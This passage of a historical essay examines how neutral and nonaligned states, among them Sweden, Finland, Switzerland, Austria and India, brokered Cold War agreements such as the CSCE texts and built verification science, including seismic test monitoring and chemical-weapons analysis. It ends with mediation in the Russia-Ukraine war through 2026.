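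From 30 June the neutral and nonaligned states (N+N) took the lead and over the following weeks negotiated almost all the main compromises. Austria, for example, proposed separate working bodies for the baskets when Moscow wanted only full sessions, and the Soviet delegate soon conceded that the full meeting might set some up. In late July the N+N lost the initiative. Spain, which was in neither alliance, and direct deals between East and West settled the remaining issues.

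The main meeting that autumn went worse. President Carter's delegation attacked the Soviet record on human rights, and the Soviet delegation refused to mention humanitarian questions in the final document. On 1 February 1978 the N+N offered a full draft. Dodis' *CSCE/Neutral and Non-Aligned* describes it as a new basis for agreement with a comprehensive catalogue of provisions. The meeting ended in March with a short text of very little substance.

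The next meeting, in Madrid, lasted from November 1980 to September 1983. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and in December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. The N+N submitted a draft final document that same week and a revised one in March 1983, which became the basis of the agreed text. Hechenblaikner and Brait, in *Freedom and Security*, give the group much of the credit for keeping the process going. But Felipe González, the Spanish prime minister, proposed the last compromise in June 1983, a year after his country had joined NATO. Malta, a member of the N+N, then delayed the conclusion until September.

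### The inspectors' aircraft at Stockholm

Madrid's most useful product was a mandate for a conference on military confidence-building, an idea that had come from France. The rules of 1975 on this subject were weak. In May 1974 Moscow had offered to announce only very large manoeuvres near its borders, usually to its neighbours and five days ahead. West Germany would have settled for a strip of Soviet territory 500 to 700 kilometres wide, and the Final Act covered 250. The Stockholm conference of 1984–1986 went much further:

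| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | If the host chose to invite them | Required from 17,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right to refuse |

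The last row would have surprised the test ban negotiators of 1962, to whom Khrushchev had also offered three inspections. The Soviet position changed in August 1986, when the chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, travelled to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection from the ground and the air.

That left a dispute about whose aircraft the inspectors would use. NATO governments wanted to bring their own, but Moscow objected that foreign military aircraft could spy on whatever they flew over. Moscow wanted the inspected country to supply the aircraft, but then a Soviet pilot might keep the inspectors away from what they had come to see. One proposal was for neutral states to provide the aircraft and crews, which would have removed both fears and given the neutrals a permanent part in checking compliance.

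The conference did not adopt the proposal. Under the final text, the two governments concerned choose the aircraft by mutual agreement, so the host can insist on its own. But the aircraft must give the inspectors a continuous view of the ground, and the inspectors choose the route, height and speed. One of them may watch the navigation instruments and consult the crew's maps. These rules gave inspectors most of the protection a neutral pilot would have provided. Sir Michael Wright had offered Moscow much the same bargain in 1962. An American team carried out the first inspection in the Soviet Union in August 1987, near Minsk.

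### How much of the Final Act was the neutrals' work?

Sceptics of the neutrals' influence can point first to the text on borders, the part that Moscow cared about most. West Germany and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves in the spring of 1974 that frontiers were inviolable. Bonn also needed a sentence allowing frontiers to change peacefully, to keep German reunification possible. The draft under discussion in April 1974 said that they could change "only" in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement. West German diplomats thought this sounded like a prohibition, so they argued for a positive wording. They also argued about the commas. Washington and Moscow settled the clause in March 1975 without involving the neutrals or consulting the other allies. Italian diplomats complained that the superpowers had sacrificed European interests.

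A 1972 Swiss report, which Bürgisser and Zala quote, accepted that the "real laboratory" of the conference lay in NATO and the European Community. British diplomats credited the outcome mostly to the unity of those two groups, but added that the neutral and nonaligned delegations had helped, especially with the third basket. In Swissinfo's *50 years of the Helsinki Accords*, Bürgisser said that success depended above all on whether the two blocs were willing to compromise.

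The neutrals' western sympathies also showed at the conference. The title of Gilde's article translates as "No neutral mediators". At the Helsinki summit, Kreisky told the leaders that coexistence could not extend to ideology. Soviet officials later joked that he had declared war on communism, but they kept using Austrian drafts.

Historians who have worked in the neutrals' archives rate their contribution higher. Gilde, who used Austrian and Finnish foreign ministry files, concludes that the CSCE largely owed its success to the N+N, but also that at Belgrade they could achieve nothing without concessions from both superpowers. Both judgements can be true. The blocs decided what was possible, but many possible agreements still needed someone to draft wording that neither side had to reject.

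The events of June 1974 are the strongest evidence for this. Washington and Moscow had a wording they both liked but could not get it accepted, even when Finland presented it. The other delegations accepted it once the N+N had added what the Nine wanted. The choice of Finland is also revealing, because the Americans had first suggested having a Warsaw Pact delegation present the text. The documents do not explain the change, but western delegations were already suspicious of the Finnish version, and a Bulgarian one would have had less chance.

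At the CSCE's next follow-up meeting, in Vienna from 1986 to 1989, the neutral and nonaligned states had little to offer on cutting NATO and Warsaw Pact forces, and their own security interests differed, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *The CSCE Follow-up Meeting in Vienna (1986-1989)*. They did better on human rights, where Austria and Switzerland submitted a comprehensive draft in July 1987. Most of it went into the final document of January 1989.

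## Swedish seismologists and Finnish chemists as builders of verification

The Stockholm conference of 1986 decided against using neutral aircraft and crews for its inspections. Neutral states contributed more to verifying arms agreements when scientists could prepare much of the work in advance. Swedish seismologists led the group that designed a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear tests, and Finnish chemists published methods for identifying chemical weapons. Both efforts began about twenty years before there was a treaty they could help verify.

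### The "detection club" and the Hagfors array

Sweden was one of the eight states that proposed a scientific commission on nuclear tests in 1962, and it kept looking for a way around the dispute over inspections. It invited scientists from Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy to a meeting in May 1966, according to *Swedish Disarmament Bid*, a newspaper report from that April. The aim was to form a "detection club" whose members would pool their seismic records. More data from stations outside the superpowers' territory would reduce the number of doubtful tremors that needed an on-site inspection.

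Moscow was cautiously interested. It told its delegate in Geneva, in instructions available in translation from the Wilson Center, that the club deserved attention if it could lead to a ban on underground tests. But it wanted members to supply data only voluntarily, with no obligation to admit inspectors. Moscow made the same points to its Polish allies in guidance also held in the Wilson Center's archive.

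Sweden worked with its neighbours too. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe a meeting that the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal chaired in January 1966, which led to a committee of Nordic experts. The committee studied seismic arrays, which are groups of seismometers that work together:

1. A seismic wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, depending on where it comes from.
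2. Analysts pick a direction and shift the records to remove the delays they would expect from it.
3. They add the records together. A signal from that direction grows, while the background noise partly cancels out because it differs from place to place.

If the noise at each instrument is independent, adding *N* records makes the signal *N* times larger but the noise only √*N* times larger. Twenty-five instruments therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio about fivefold. The committee thought a very large array could detect events up to 1.5 magnitude units smaller than a single seismometer could, with signals about a thirtieth of the amplitude.

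The Nordic countries never built a common station. Norway accepted an American offer to pay for a large array, and Sweden built its own at Hagfors, near the Norwegian border. *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms from aftershocks of the Novaya Zemlya explosion* (Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons) shows that the Hagfors array had three stations in a triangle. Myrdal, by then minister of disarmament, opened it in 1969. *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors* (Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic) states that its purpose was to record nuclear tests for research and to share the data with other countries. Local people nevertheless called the main building the "Secret house".

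The array belonged to Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which had also worked on nuclear weapons for Sweden, a history that Jonter has studied. The institute made its measurements public, announcing, for instance, that the number of nuclear tests worldwide had fallen by nearly half in 1985 (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Tests Down by Nearly Half in 1985*).

### The Group of Scientific Experts

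In July 1973 seismologists from several countries met at the disarmament conference in Geneva, the successor to the Eighteen-Nation Committee. Two young researchers from the Swedish institute, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything definite. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one in the spring of 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

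*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by an Italian member of the group from the start, lists the countries that took part. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact state at the first session that August, but the Soviet Union and its other European allies had all sent experts by the following summer. By then 27 countries had attended, including India, Egypt, Nigeria and Finland.

The group elected a Swede, Ulf Ericsson, as chairman. He served until he died in November 1982, and Dahlman then held the post until the group finished its work in 1996. Frode Ringdal of Norway was scientific secretary for all twenty years. Most international bodies rotate their chairs, and Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, thinks the continuity helped. He also thinks it helped that the group had official status, which made governments more willing to pay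 for stations and experiments, and that taking part did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty. These advantages are plausible, though Dahlman is judging his own work, and they have little to do with Swedish neutrality.

For political reasons, the group's mandate covered only seismology, although a nuclear explosion can also leave traces in the air and the sea. The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process it. Every station would routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording, called a waveform, only when another country asked for it.

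Waveforms were a sensitive subject because they contain far more information. The Soviet delegation wanted to move slowly until July 1986, when its ambassador, Viktor Israelyan, surprised the group by proposing to use waveforms much more. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power the year before. Soviet seismologists also began attending workshops outside Geneva again after many years away.

### Three technical tests

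The group tried out its design in three worldwide experiments:

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 75 stations in 37 countries | Similar to 1984 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries by the end |
| Data | Measurements only, mostly over the world weather service's network | Measurements and digital waveforms | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, and others on request |
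| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |

The experiments of 1984 and 1991 dealt mainly with ordinary earthquakes. These were useful practice because the system had to locate every event before anyone could judge whether it was a bomb. In the 1970s analysts read seismograms by eye and sent the figures by telex, but in 1991 the centres exchanged about three megabytes of data a day over dedicated links.

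The 1991 test led the group to replace its four centres with one and divide the stations into two tiers, because computers and communications had improved so much. About fifty primary stations would transmit continuously, and roughly a hundred auxiliary stations would supply recordings when the centre needed them to locate an event more precisely.

The United States offered to host the single centre in Arlington, Virginia. The centre had about fifty full-time staff and cost some 30 million dollars a year, most of it paid by American taxpayers. The software was the hardest part because nothing comparable existed. It had to identify which of the thousands of signals from around the world came from the same event. Ringdal and his colleague Tormod Kværna had developed one method, which covered the globe with a grid of imaginary sources and checked which grid point best fit the arrival times.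 The centre's reviewed bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events.

### The monitoring system of 1996

Negotiations on a full test ban began in Geneva in 1994, after the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. The conference had instructed the negotiators to take the group's work into account. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a full ban alive when governments had little interest in one. By 1994 the group also had a design that was about to run on real data.

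The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Its monitoring system has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Most of the primary stations came from the third experiment, and the negotiators made only slight changes to the group's proposal for the auxiliary stations, which include Hagfors. The system also has 80 stations that sample the air for radioactivity, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. A British scientist, Peter Marshall, chaired the experts who put these networks together. The United States gave the Arlington software to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

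The organisation sends its data and analysis to all member states but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, much as the eight states had suggested in 1962. The treaty has not entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The stations operate anyway, and they detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

### Finland's chemists

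Finland began a research project on chemical weapons in 1973. Its scientists developed ways to identify the chemicals in a sample, their breakdown products and the materials used to make them. According to the University of Helsinki, this was the first research of its kind outside the military, and it made independent testing methods possible. The university is praising its own project, but its point about independent testing is sound. If a military laboratory announces that it has found nerve gas without explaining how, other governments have to take its word.

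The Finns began publishing their methods in 1977. VERIFIN's *Blue Book* counts 22 volumes by 1994, covering analytical methods, reference data and training. Finland presented them in Geneva while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1988 the project also started a computer database of the chemicals the convention was to cover. The database later became an official reference for identifying them.

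The project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, in 1994, funded mostly by the Finnish foreign ministry. In November 1998 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, designated it as one of the first laboratories to analyse samples on the OPCW's behalf. OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents* describes the materials VERIFIN has studied, from air and soil to the liquids soldiers use for decontamination.

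The methods have since become an international effort. According to the University of Helsinki's *The New Blue Book*, more than seventy authors and reviewers from 22 laboratories wrote the 2011 and 2017 editions, with VERIFIN as coordinator. The latest edition appeared in 2023, the year Finland joined NATO. VERIFIN still says its purpose is to support chemical disarmament, so its task appears unchanged. This doesn't show whether Moscow trusts Finnish results as much as it did before, but a government that doubts a result can repeat the analysis with published methods.

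### The six nations' offer

In the 1980s the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help the superpowers monitor a halt to nuclear tests. The six had first met in New Delhi in January 1985. Greece was in NATO, so not all of them were outsiders. They wrote to Gorbachev and Reagan three times between October 1985 and April 1986 to ask them to suspend tests, according to a later letter published in the Revista Mexicana de Política Exterior, *Mensaje de los jefes de Estado y de Gobierno de Argentina, Grecia* (1986). On 7 August 1986 they met again at Ixtapa in Mexico and issued a declaration, which the United Nations (1986) circulated.

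The Soviet Union had already stopped testing on its own. Gorbachev extended the pause on 18 August, in a statement that Atomwaffen A-Z (1986) reproduces. The United States kept testing. Reagan sent the six a detailed reply, and they thanked him for it in a parallel letter in the Revista Mexicana de Política Exterior, but he wanted something different.

Reagan was concerned with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed but not ratified it, and some Americans suspected Moscow of breaking the limit. In a statement on verification, Reagan invited Soviet scientists to Nevada in April 1986 to examine CORRTEX, an American system that measures the force of an explosion from close by. He would move towards ratification if Moscow agreed to use a similar method. In 1988 each superpower measured an explosion at the other's test site.

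The six had offered to monitor a halt to testing that Washington did not want, so better instruments or stricter neutrality would not have helped them. In January 1988 they proposed that the UN monitor a test ban instead, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*.

### NORSAR, an array in a NATO country

Norway is the best test of whether the seismologists had to come from neutral countries. It was a founding member of NATO, and the Pentagon's research agency paid for its seismic array, NORSAR, because the rock of south-eastern Norway was good for recording Soviet explosions. Norway completed the original array in 1970, with 132 short-period seismometers spread over an area 110 kilometres across.

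The 1968 agreement between the two governments let anyone have the data. The Norwegians put the data centre outside the fence of their defence research establishment to show that it was open. Scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, came to work there. In June 1985 NORSAR demonstrated a new, smaller array to 84 visitors from 41 countries. Chinese experts came in 1986 and Soviet experts in 1987, including the future Russian minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov. A Norwegian diplomat heard him tell his colleagues that it was "amazing".

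NORSAR also helped answer an objection to the test ban, that a country could hide a test by setting it off just after an earthquake. On 14 September 1979 the array recorded a large earthquake in Kamchatka and, a minute later, a Soviet explosion of less than one kiloton in Kazakhstan. The earthquake hid the explosion at the frequencies analysts normally used, but the explosion stood out clearly at higher ones. A government that tried this would therefore run a serious risk of being caught.

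The array's most awkward result for Washington concerned the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists usually estimated the size of an explosion from its P wave, the first wave to arrive. The rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of this wave, while the older, more stable rock in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Anyone who judged Soviet tests by the American tests in Nevada would therefore overestimate their size.

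In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli suggested that a later wave, called Lg, would be more reliable than the P wave. NORSAR's scientists measured Lg from 4,000 kilometres away and found that tests in the southern part of the Soviet site produced P waves that were unusually strong relative to their Lg waves. The exchange of 1988 let them check this. The American and Soviet explosions were of similar size, but their P waves at NORSAR's small array had magnitudes of 5.1 and 6.9, a roughly sixtyfold difference in amplitude. The yield estimated from the Soviet explosion's Lg wave was within the limit.

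A laboratory in a NATO country, with American money, produced evidence that helped to clear the Soviet Union. This is hard to reconcile with the view that an ally's scientists could only support Washington's case. Ringdal and colleagues all worked at NORSAR and naturally stress its part, but the instruments at the test sites and Nuttli's idea also deserve credit.

A review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo reports that NORSAR had registered every explosion in the test records the superpowers opened after the Cold War. However, its published bulletin left out a third-of-a-kiloton explosion that Soviet scientists set off next to a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. NORSAR's automatic system had detected it, but an analyst thought the signal too poor to include, so other countries could not have learned of the explosion from the bulletin. The newspaper *Izvestiya* revealed it in 1992.

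Ringdal served as the expert group's secretary even though he came from a NATO country, and he did not hide his western ties. While he held the post, he briefed a committee of the North Atlantic Assembly, a body of parliamentarians from NATO countries, in *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, 1987). It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a chairman from a NATO country in 1976, when it did not attend the group's first session. A Swedish proposal and a Swedish chairman may have made it easier for the Soviet Union to join.

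Being outside NATO could also be a drawback. The United States wanted to put one of its new arrays in northern Finland, but the plan met Finnish political resistance, so NORSAR built the array in northern Norway in 1987. Finland built its own array in the south with Norwegian help.

### How neutral were the neutrals?

Sweden was less neutral than it claimed. *Had There Been a War* (1994), the report of the official Commission on Neutrality Policy, described how Sweden had prepared between 1949 and 1969 to receive western military help. In 1959 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told parliament that a credible policy of neutrality ruled out preparing for or discussing military cooperation with members of a great-power alliance. A few years earlier, a secret memorandum for a defence committee had discussed western help, including atomic strikes on an invasion fleet, and noted that Sweden had already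 made some of the preparations. The committee's public report left the subject out.

In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a policy of encouraging Norway and Denmark to keep up discreet contacts with the Swedish armed forces. The commission did not study intelligence cooperation in detail, though this would matter most for a country that recorded Soviet explosions. Its inquiry also ends in the year Hagfors opened.

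Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, many of which chose it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and the West German intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Iran and Algeria were both customers during the hostage crisis, so Washington could read some of the messages of Algeria, its go-between.

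The Crypto case does more damage to the idea of a neutral tester than the Swedish one. Crypto's customers relied on a sealed machine from a Swiss company, and few of them could find the weakness themselves. Sweden's secret ties might have tempted it to misreport a Soviet test, but the same seismic waves reached stations in dozens of other countries, including the Soviet Union, so a false record from Hagfors would have disagreed with theirs.

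### What made a tester credible

The Swedish seismologists and Finnish chemists depended less on their governments' reputations than on letting others check their work. Because their methods were open and the data were shared, a suspicious government could repeat an analysis and look for mistakes in the original records. The expert group could accept a data centre in Virginia that the United States paid for because any member state that distrusted the centre's conclusions could use the shared data to draw its own.

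Seismologists had a further advantage because they could take measurements from outside the country they were watching. Even if Moscow refused inspectors, the waves from a large explosion would still cross its borders. But outsiders misjudged the size of Soviet tests until they understood the rock beneath the test sites, and seismic waves can show that there was an explosion without proving that it was nuclear.

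Chemists, unlike seismologists, can rarely work from a distance. They need a sample, just as testers of an AI model need access to it. Somebody has to collect the sample and guard it on the way to the laboratory. Using Finland's published methods, a laboratory could tell what was in a sample, but not whether the host country had let inspectors take it from the right place. The test-ban treaty also provides for on-site inspections when distant instruments can't settle a case, but these can begin only once the treaty enters into force.

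## What happened when go-betweens moved towards a side

Sweden prepared in secret to receive western military help while its diplomats worked on the test ban. Some go-betweens have moved towards one side in public. India signed a treaty with Moscow in 1971, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Finland and Sweden then joined NATO. The best available evidence of what rivals lose when a go-between moves towards one side is what these states could no longer do afterwards. The evidence is imperfect because governments tend to change their alignment in a crisis, and the crisis also changes what the rivals want from a go-between.

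### India's treaty with Moscow

In the 1950s India could take other countries' ideas to Moscow. *Austria, Neutrality and Non-Alignment* (Köchler, 2021) describes one case, from when four armies still occupied Austria. On 20 June 1953 the Austrian foreign minister, Karl Gruber, met Nehru at the Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort. Gruber said Austria might promise to stay out of military alliances, and asked Nehru to sound out the Soviet government. India's ambassador in Moscow presented the idea to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as his own, so that Austria was not committed to anything. Molotov called the idea useful but not sufficient.

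The western powers were sceptical, and the British complained that Nehru had not consulted them. Köchler calls the meeting the foundation of the 1955 treaty that freed Austria. That is generous, since Moscow took almost two more years to agree, but the episode shows how much access India had to both sides.

India moved closer to Moscow in 1971, when it expected a war with Pakistan. Both the United States and China were friendly with Pakistan, and in July Kissinger had used it as the starting point for a secret trip to Beijing. India and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year treaty on 9 August. The text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* (1971). It has four provisions that bear on India's position between the blocs:

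- Neither country would join a military alliance directed against the other, or let anyone use its territory to do the other military damage.
- Neither would help a third party that was fighting the other.
- If anyone attacked or threatened either country, the two would immediately consult on how to remove the threat.
- The Soviet Union respected India's policy of nonalignment.

India's treaty with Moscow did not oblige either country to fight for the other. The CIA's *Soviet Treaty-Making in the Third World* notes that Egypt's treaty with Moscow dealt with Soviet military assistance, while India's had nothing equivalent. Soviet officials apparently regarded India's commitments as among the least binding they had obtained. India could also argue that the 1961 criteria for nonaligned states allowed such a pact, since its quarrel was with Pakistan.

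India nevertheless lost its role supervising the ceasefire in Vietnam soon afterwards. Since 1954 it had chaired the ceasefire commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, with Canada and Poland as the other members. When the United States and North Vietnam agreed on a new ceasefire in January 1973, they chose Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland to supervise it. Indonesia in effect took India's place. It was a founding member of the Non-Aligned Movement, but by then it leaned towards Washington.

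The treaty was only part of the reason. Washington had sided with Pakistan in the war of December 1971, and India had angered South Vietnam by upgrading its mission in Hanoi to an embassy. The parties easily found another nonaligned supervisor, but the new commission did no better than the old one, and Canada left it within months. Any supervisor would have struggled while both Vietnamese governments still hoped to win the war.

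The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was a harder test of India's independence. On 14 January 1980 the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 18, with 18 abstentions, to call for the immediate withdrawal of foreign troops. India abstained. Its representative had told the Assembly that the Soviet troops had come at the Afghan government's request, and that India trusted Moscow's assurance that they would leave when asked. Indian leaders privately urged the Soviet leadership to withdraw, but with no visible effect.

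The UN was the go-between in the Afghan war. Its envoy, Diego Cordovez of Ecuador, began talks in Geneva in 1982. They were indirect because Pakistan refused to negotiate face to face with a government that Soviet troops had installed. The talks produced an agreement in 1988, after Gorbachev had decided to withdraw Soviet troops. Pakistan was one of the parties and had fought three wars with India, so it would hardly have accepted an Indian mediator even if India had not signed a treaty with the Soviet Union.

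India still hosted meetings and drafted texts after it moved towards the Soviet Union. In February 1981 the foreign ministers of the nonaligned states met in New Delhi and called for the withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan, in a text that did not name the Soviet Union. Four years later the leaders of the six nations that wanted to monitor a halt to nuclear tests held their first meeting there. India later loosened its tie with Moscow. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the treaty that India signed with Russia in 1993 had no equivalent of the article on consultation in its Soviet treaty. A state that moves towards a great power can therefore move away again, although India did so only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

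### Cuba in the chair

Cuba was much closer to Moscow than India ever was. It belonged to the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, depended on Soviet aid, and had troops fighting in Angola and Ethiopia with Soviet weapons. In September 1979 it hosted the Non-Aligned Movement's summit in Havana, and it chaired the movement until 1983.

Castro wanted the movement to treat the socialist countries as its natural allies. Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia, the movement's last surviving major founder, travelled to Havana at 87 to oppose him. The final declaration left the idea out, but Burma, U Thant's country, thought the movement had moved too far towards the socialist countries and withdrew.

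Three months after Cuba became chairman of the Non-Aligned Movement, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which was also a member. In January 1980 most of the other members voted for a UN resolution calling for foreign troops to withdraw, but Cuba voted against it. Cuba also gave up its campaign for a Security Council seat, after more than two months of deadlocked voting. It offered to mediate between Afghanistan and Pakistan, and later between Iran and Iraq, but both efforts failed.

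Cuba's alignment does not explain much of this failure, because the movement had never been an effective mediator as a body. Its 1961 letters on Berlin had little effect, even though Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither bloc, hosted that year's summit. Individual members did better. Algeria, for example, brokered the release of the American hostages in Tehran while Cuba held the chair. Cuba's alignment reduced the movement's collective authority somewhat, but it did not stop other members from mediating on their own.

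### The European neutrals separate

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland stopped working as a group soon after the Cold War. The Swiss National Museum's *Parting company the neutral way* dates the break to the beginning of the 1990s, when neutrality had lost some of its relevance. In December 1992 Swiss voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area, a free-trade arrangement with the European Community. The other three joined the European Union in 1995. The group had specialised in finding wording that two alliances could accept, and it had little left to draft after one of them dissolved in 1991.

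Diplomats from these countries continued to mediate individually. When Russian-backed forces began fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the Helsinki conference, sent an envoy to chair talks between Russia and Ukraine. Between 2014 and 2022 the post went to a Swiss, an Austrian, another Swiss and a Finn. Hundreds of unarmed OSCE monitors in Ukraine also recorded ceasefire violations on both sides.

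Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended both arrangements. On 31 March Russia blocked the renewal of the monitors' mandate. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO about seven weeks later, so their applications cannot have been the cause.

Finland joined NATO on 4 April 2023 and Sweden on 7 March 2024. Gärtner argues that they gave up their value as a buffer and that Russia now classes them as potential adversaries. Helsinki has probably lost its chance of hosting meetings like the one between Presidents Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in July 2018. The scientific work continued because the Finnish laboratory and the Swedish seismic array rely on published methods and shared data.

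Sweden also kept its role representing American interests in North Korea, where the United States has no embassy. Its diplomats left Pyongyang during the pandemic and returned in September 2024, six months after Sweden joined NATO. North Korea could have objected, as it did to the Czech and Polish armistice inspectors in the 1990s, but it apparently found a western embassy useful enough to overlook Sweden's NATO membership. Whether joining an alliance disqualifies a go-between seems to depend on which rival is judging and what that rival would have to give up.

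### Moscow turns down Switzerland

Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine. That summer it offered to serve as a protecting power for Ukraine in Russia and for Russia in Ukraine. Swiss and Ukrainian negotiators finished their talks on 10 August 2022. The details were secret, but according to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*, the main purpose was consular help for Ukrainians living in Russia.

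Moscow refused the next day. A foreign ministry spokesman, Ivan Nechayev, told reporters that because of the sanctions Switzerland "had unfortunately lost its status of a neutral state" and could be neither an intermediary nor a representative (Cyprus Mail, *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral*, 2022). The political analyst Daniel Warner thought this might be a tipping point. The Swiss had long argued about their neutrality among themselves, but now a permanent member of the UN Security Council had denied it existed (*Goodbye (Swiss) neutrality?*).

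Moscow gave Switzerland's alignment as its reason for refusing the mandate. This looks like strong evidence that a go-between has to stay outside the blocs, but alignment may not have been the only reason. The mandate would mainly have helped Ukrainians, so Moscow lost little by refusing it. Relations were also already poor, and FDFA's *Bilateral relations Switzerland Russia* traces the cooling to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and to Russian espionage against Swiss institutions, which became public in 2018. Moscow also left in place an older arrangement under which Switzerland represented Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia.

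The evidence would be stronger if Moscow had then accepted an outsider as protecting power, but no other state appears to have taken on the role. In February 2023 the Swiss government still listed a protecting power mandate under good offices among its measures for Ukraine (FDFA, 2023). The lack of a protecting power was a real loss for Ukrainians who needed a consul in Russia, and the new hosts of the peace talks did not make up for it.

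A dispute over nuclear inspections that autumn supports the same conclusion. American and Russian officials planned to discuss New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. They had usually met in Geneva but this time chose Cairo, reportedly because Russia no longer wanted to meet in Switzerland. Egypt was ready to host, but Russia called off the meeting shortly before it was due to start, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The two sides had found a new venue in a few weeks, but this didn't help once Russia had decided not to talk.

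### Where the talks went

The table lists the main meetings and exchanges between Russia and its opponents from the invasion to November 2026.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 7 March 2022 | Belarus | Three rounds of talks between Russia and Ukraine |
| 10 and 29 March 2022 | Antalya and Istanbul | The foreign ministers met, and later the two delegations discussed neutrality for Ukraine |
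| 22 July 2022 | Istanbul | Agreement on exporting Ukrainian grain |
| 21 September 2022 | Turkey and Saudi Arabia | Turkey helped to free 215 Ukrainians, and Saudi Arabia ten foreigners |
| 8 December 2022 | Abu Dhabi | The United States and Russia exchanged the basketball player Brittney Griner for the arms dealer Viktor Bout |
| October 2023 | Qatar | Qatar arranged the return of four Ukrainian children from Russia |
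| 1 August 2024 | Ankara | Exchange of 26 people between Russia, Belarus and several western countries |
| 18 February 2025 | Riyadh | The American and Russian foreign ministers met |
| 16 May, 2 June and 23 July 2025 | Istanbul | Direct talks between Russia and Ukraine, and agreements on large prisoner exchanges |
| 15 August 2025 | Alaska | Trump and Putin met |
| 23–24 January and 4–5 February 2026 | Abu Dhabi | Talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and an exchange of 314 prisoners |
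| 17–18 February 2026 | Geneva | The same three governments met again |
| 10–11 November 2026 | Abu Dhabi | Agreement in principle on another large prisoner exchange |

Turkey and the Gulf states took over work that the European neutrals used to do. Austria, for example, had hosted a spy exchange between the United States and Russia at Vienna airport in July 2010.

None of the replacements is neutral in the legal sense. Turkey has been in NATO since 1952 and sold armed drones to Ukraine. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all depend on American arms, and Qatar and the UAE host important American air bases. But all four hedged, staying out of the Western sanctions and keeping trade or energy ties with Russia. Moscow evidently cared more about how a government treated Russia than about the treaties it had signed.

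The UAE has been the most productive of them. On 23 October 2026 its foreign ministry announced the exchange of 270 captives from each side, the 27th exchange it had mediated. *UAE mediates new Russia-Ukraine prisoner exchange of 540 captives* (Attal, 2026) gives the total as 8,537 people, or a little over 300 per exchange. Most of the Ukrainians freed that day had been prisoners since 2022. This is a substantial achievement, although Russia and Ukraine also agreed on some of the largest exchanges directly with each other in Istanbul.

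### Back to Geneva

In February 2026 the Kremlin announced that the next round of talks with Ukraine and the United States would be in Geneva, according to The Moscow Times' *Next Round of Ukraine Talks Set for Next Week in Switzerland* (2026). Switzerland's sanctions on Russia were still in force. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, opened the meeting, and a government spokesperson said the country was "not a party to the negotiations".

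Switzerland, which hosted the Geneva talks, also joined one side's debriefing. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia hold US-mediated Geneva talks focused on 'practical issues'* (2026) reports that after the first day, the Ukrainian delegation met American officials and representatives of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland to discuss the results and coordinate their next steps. The Russians still returned the next morning.

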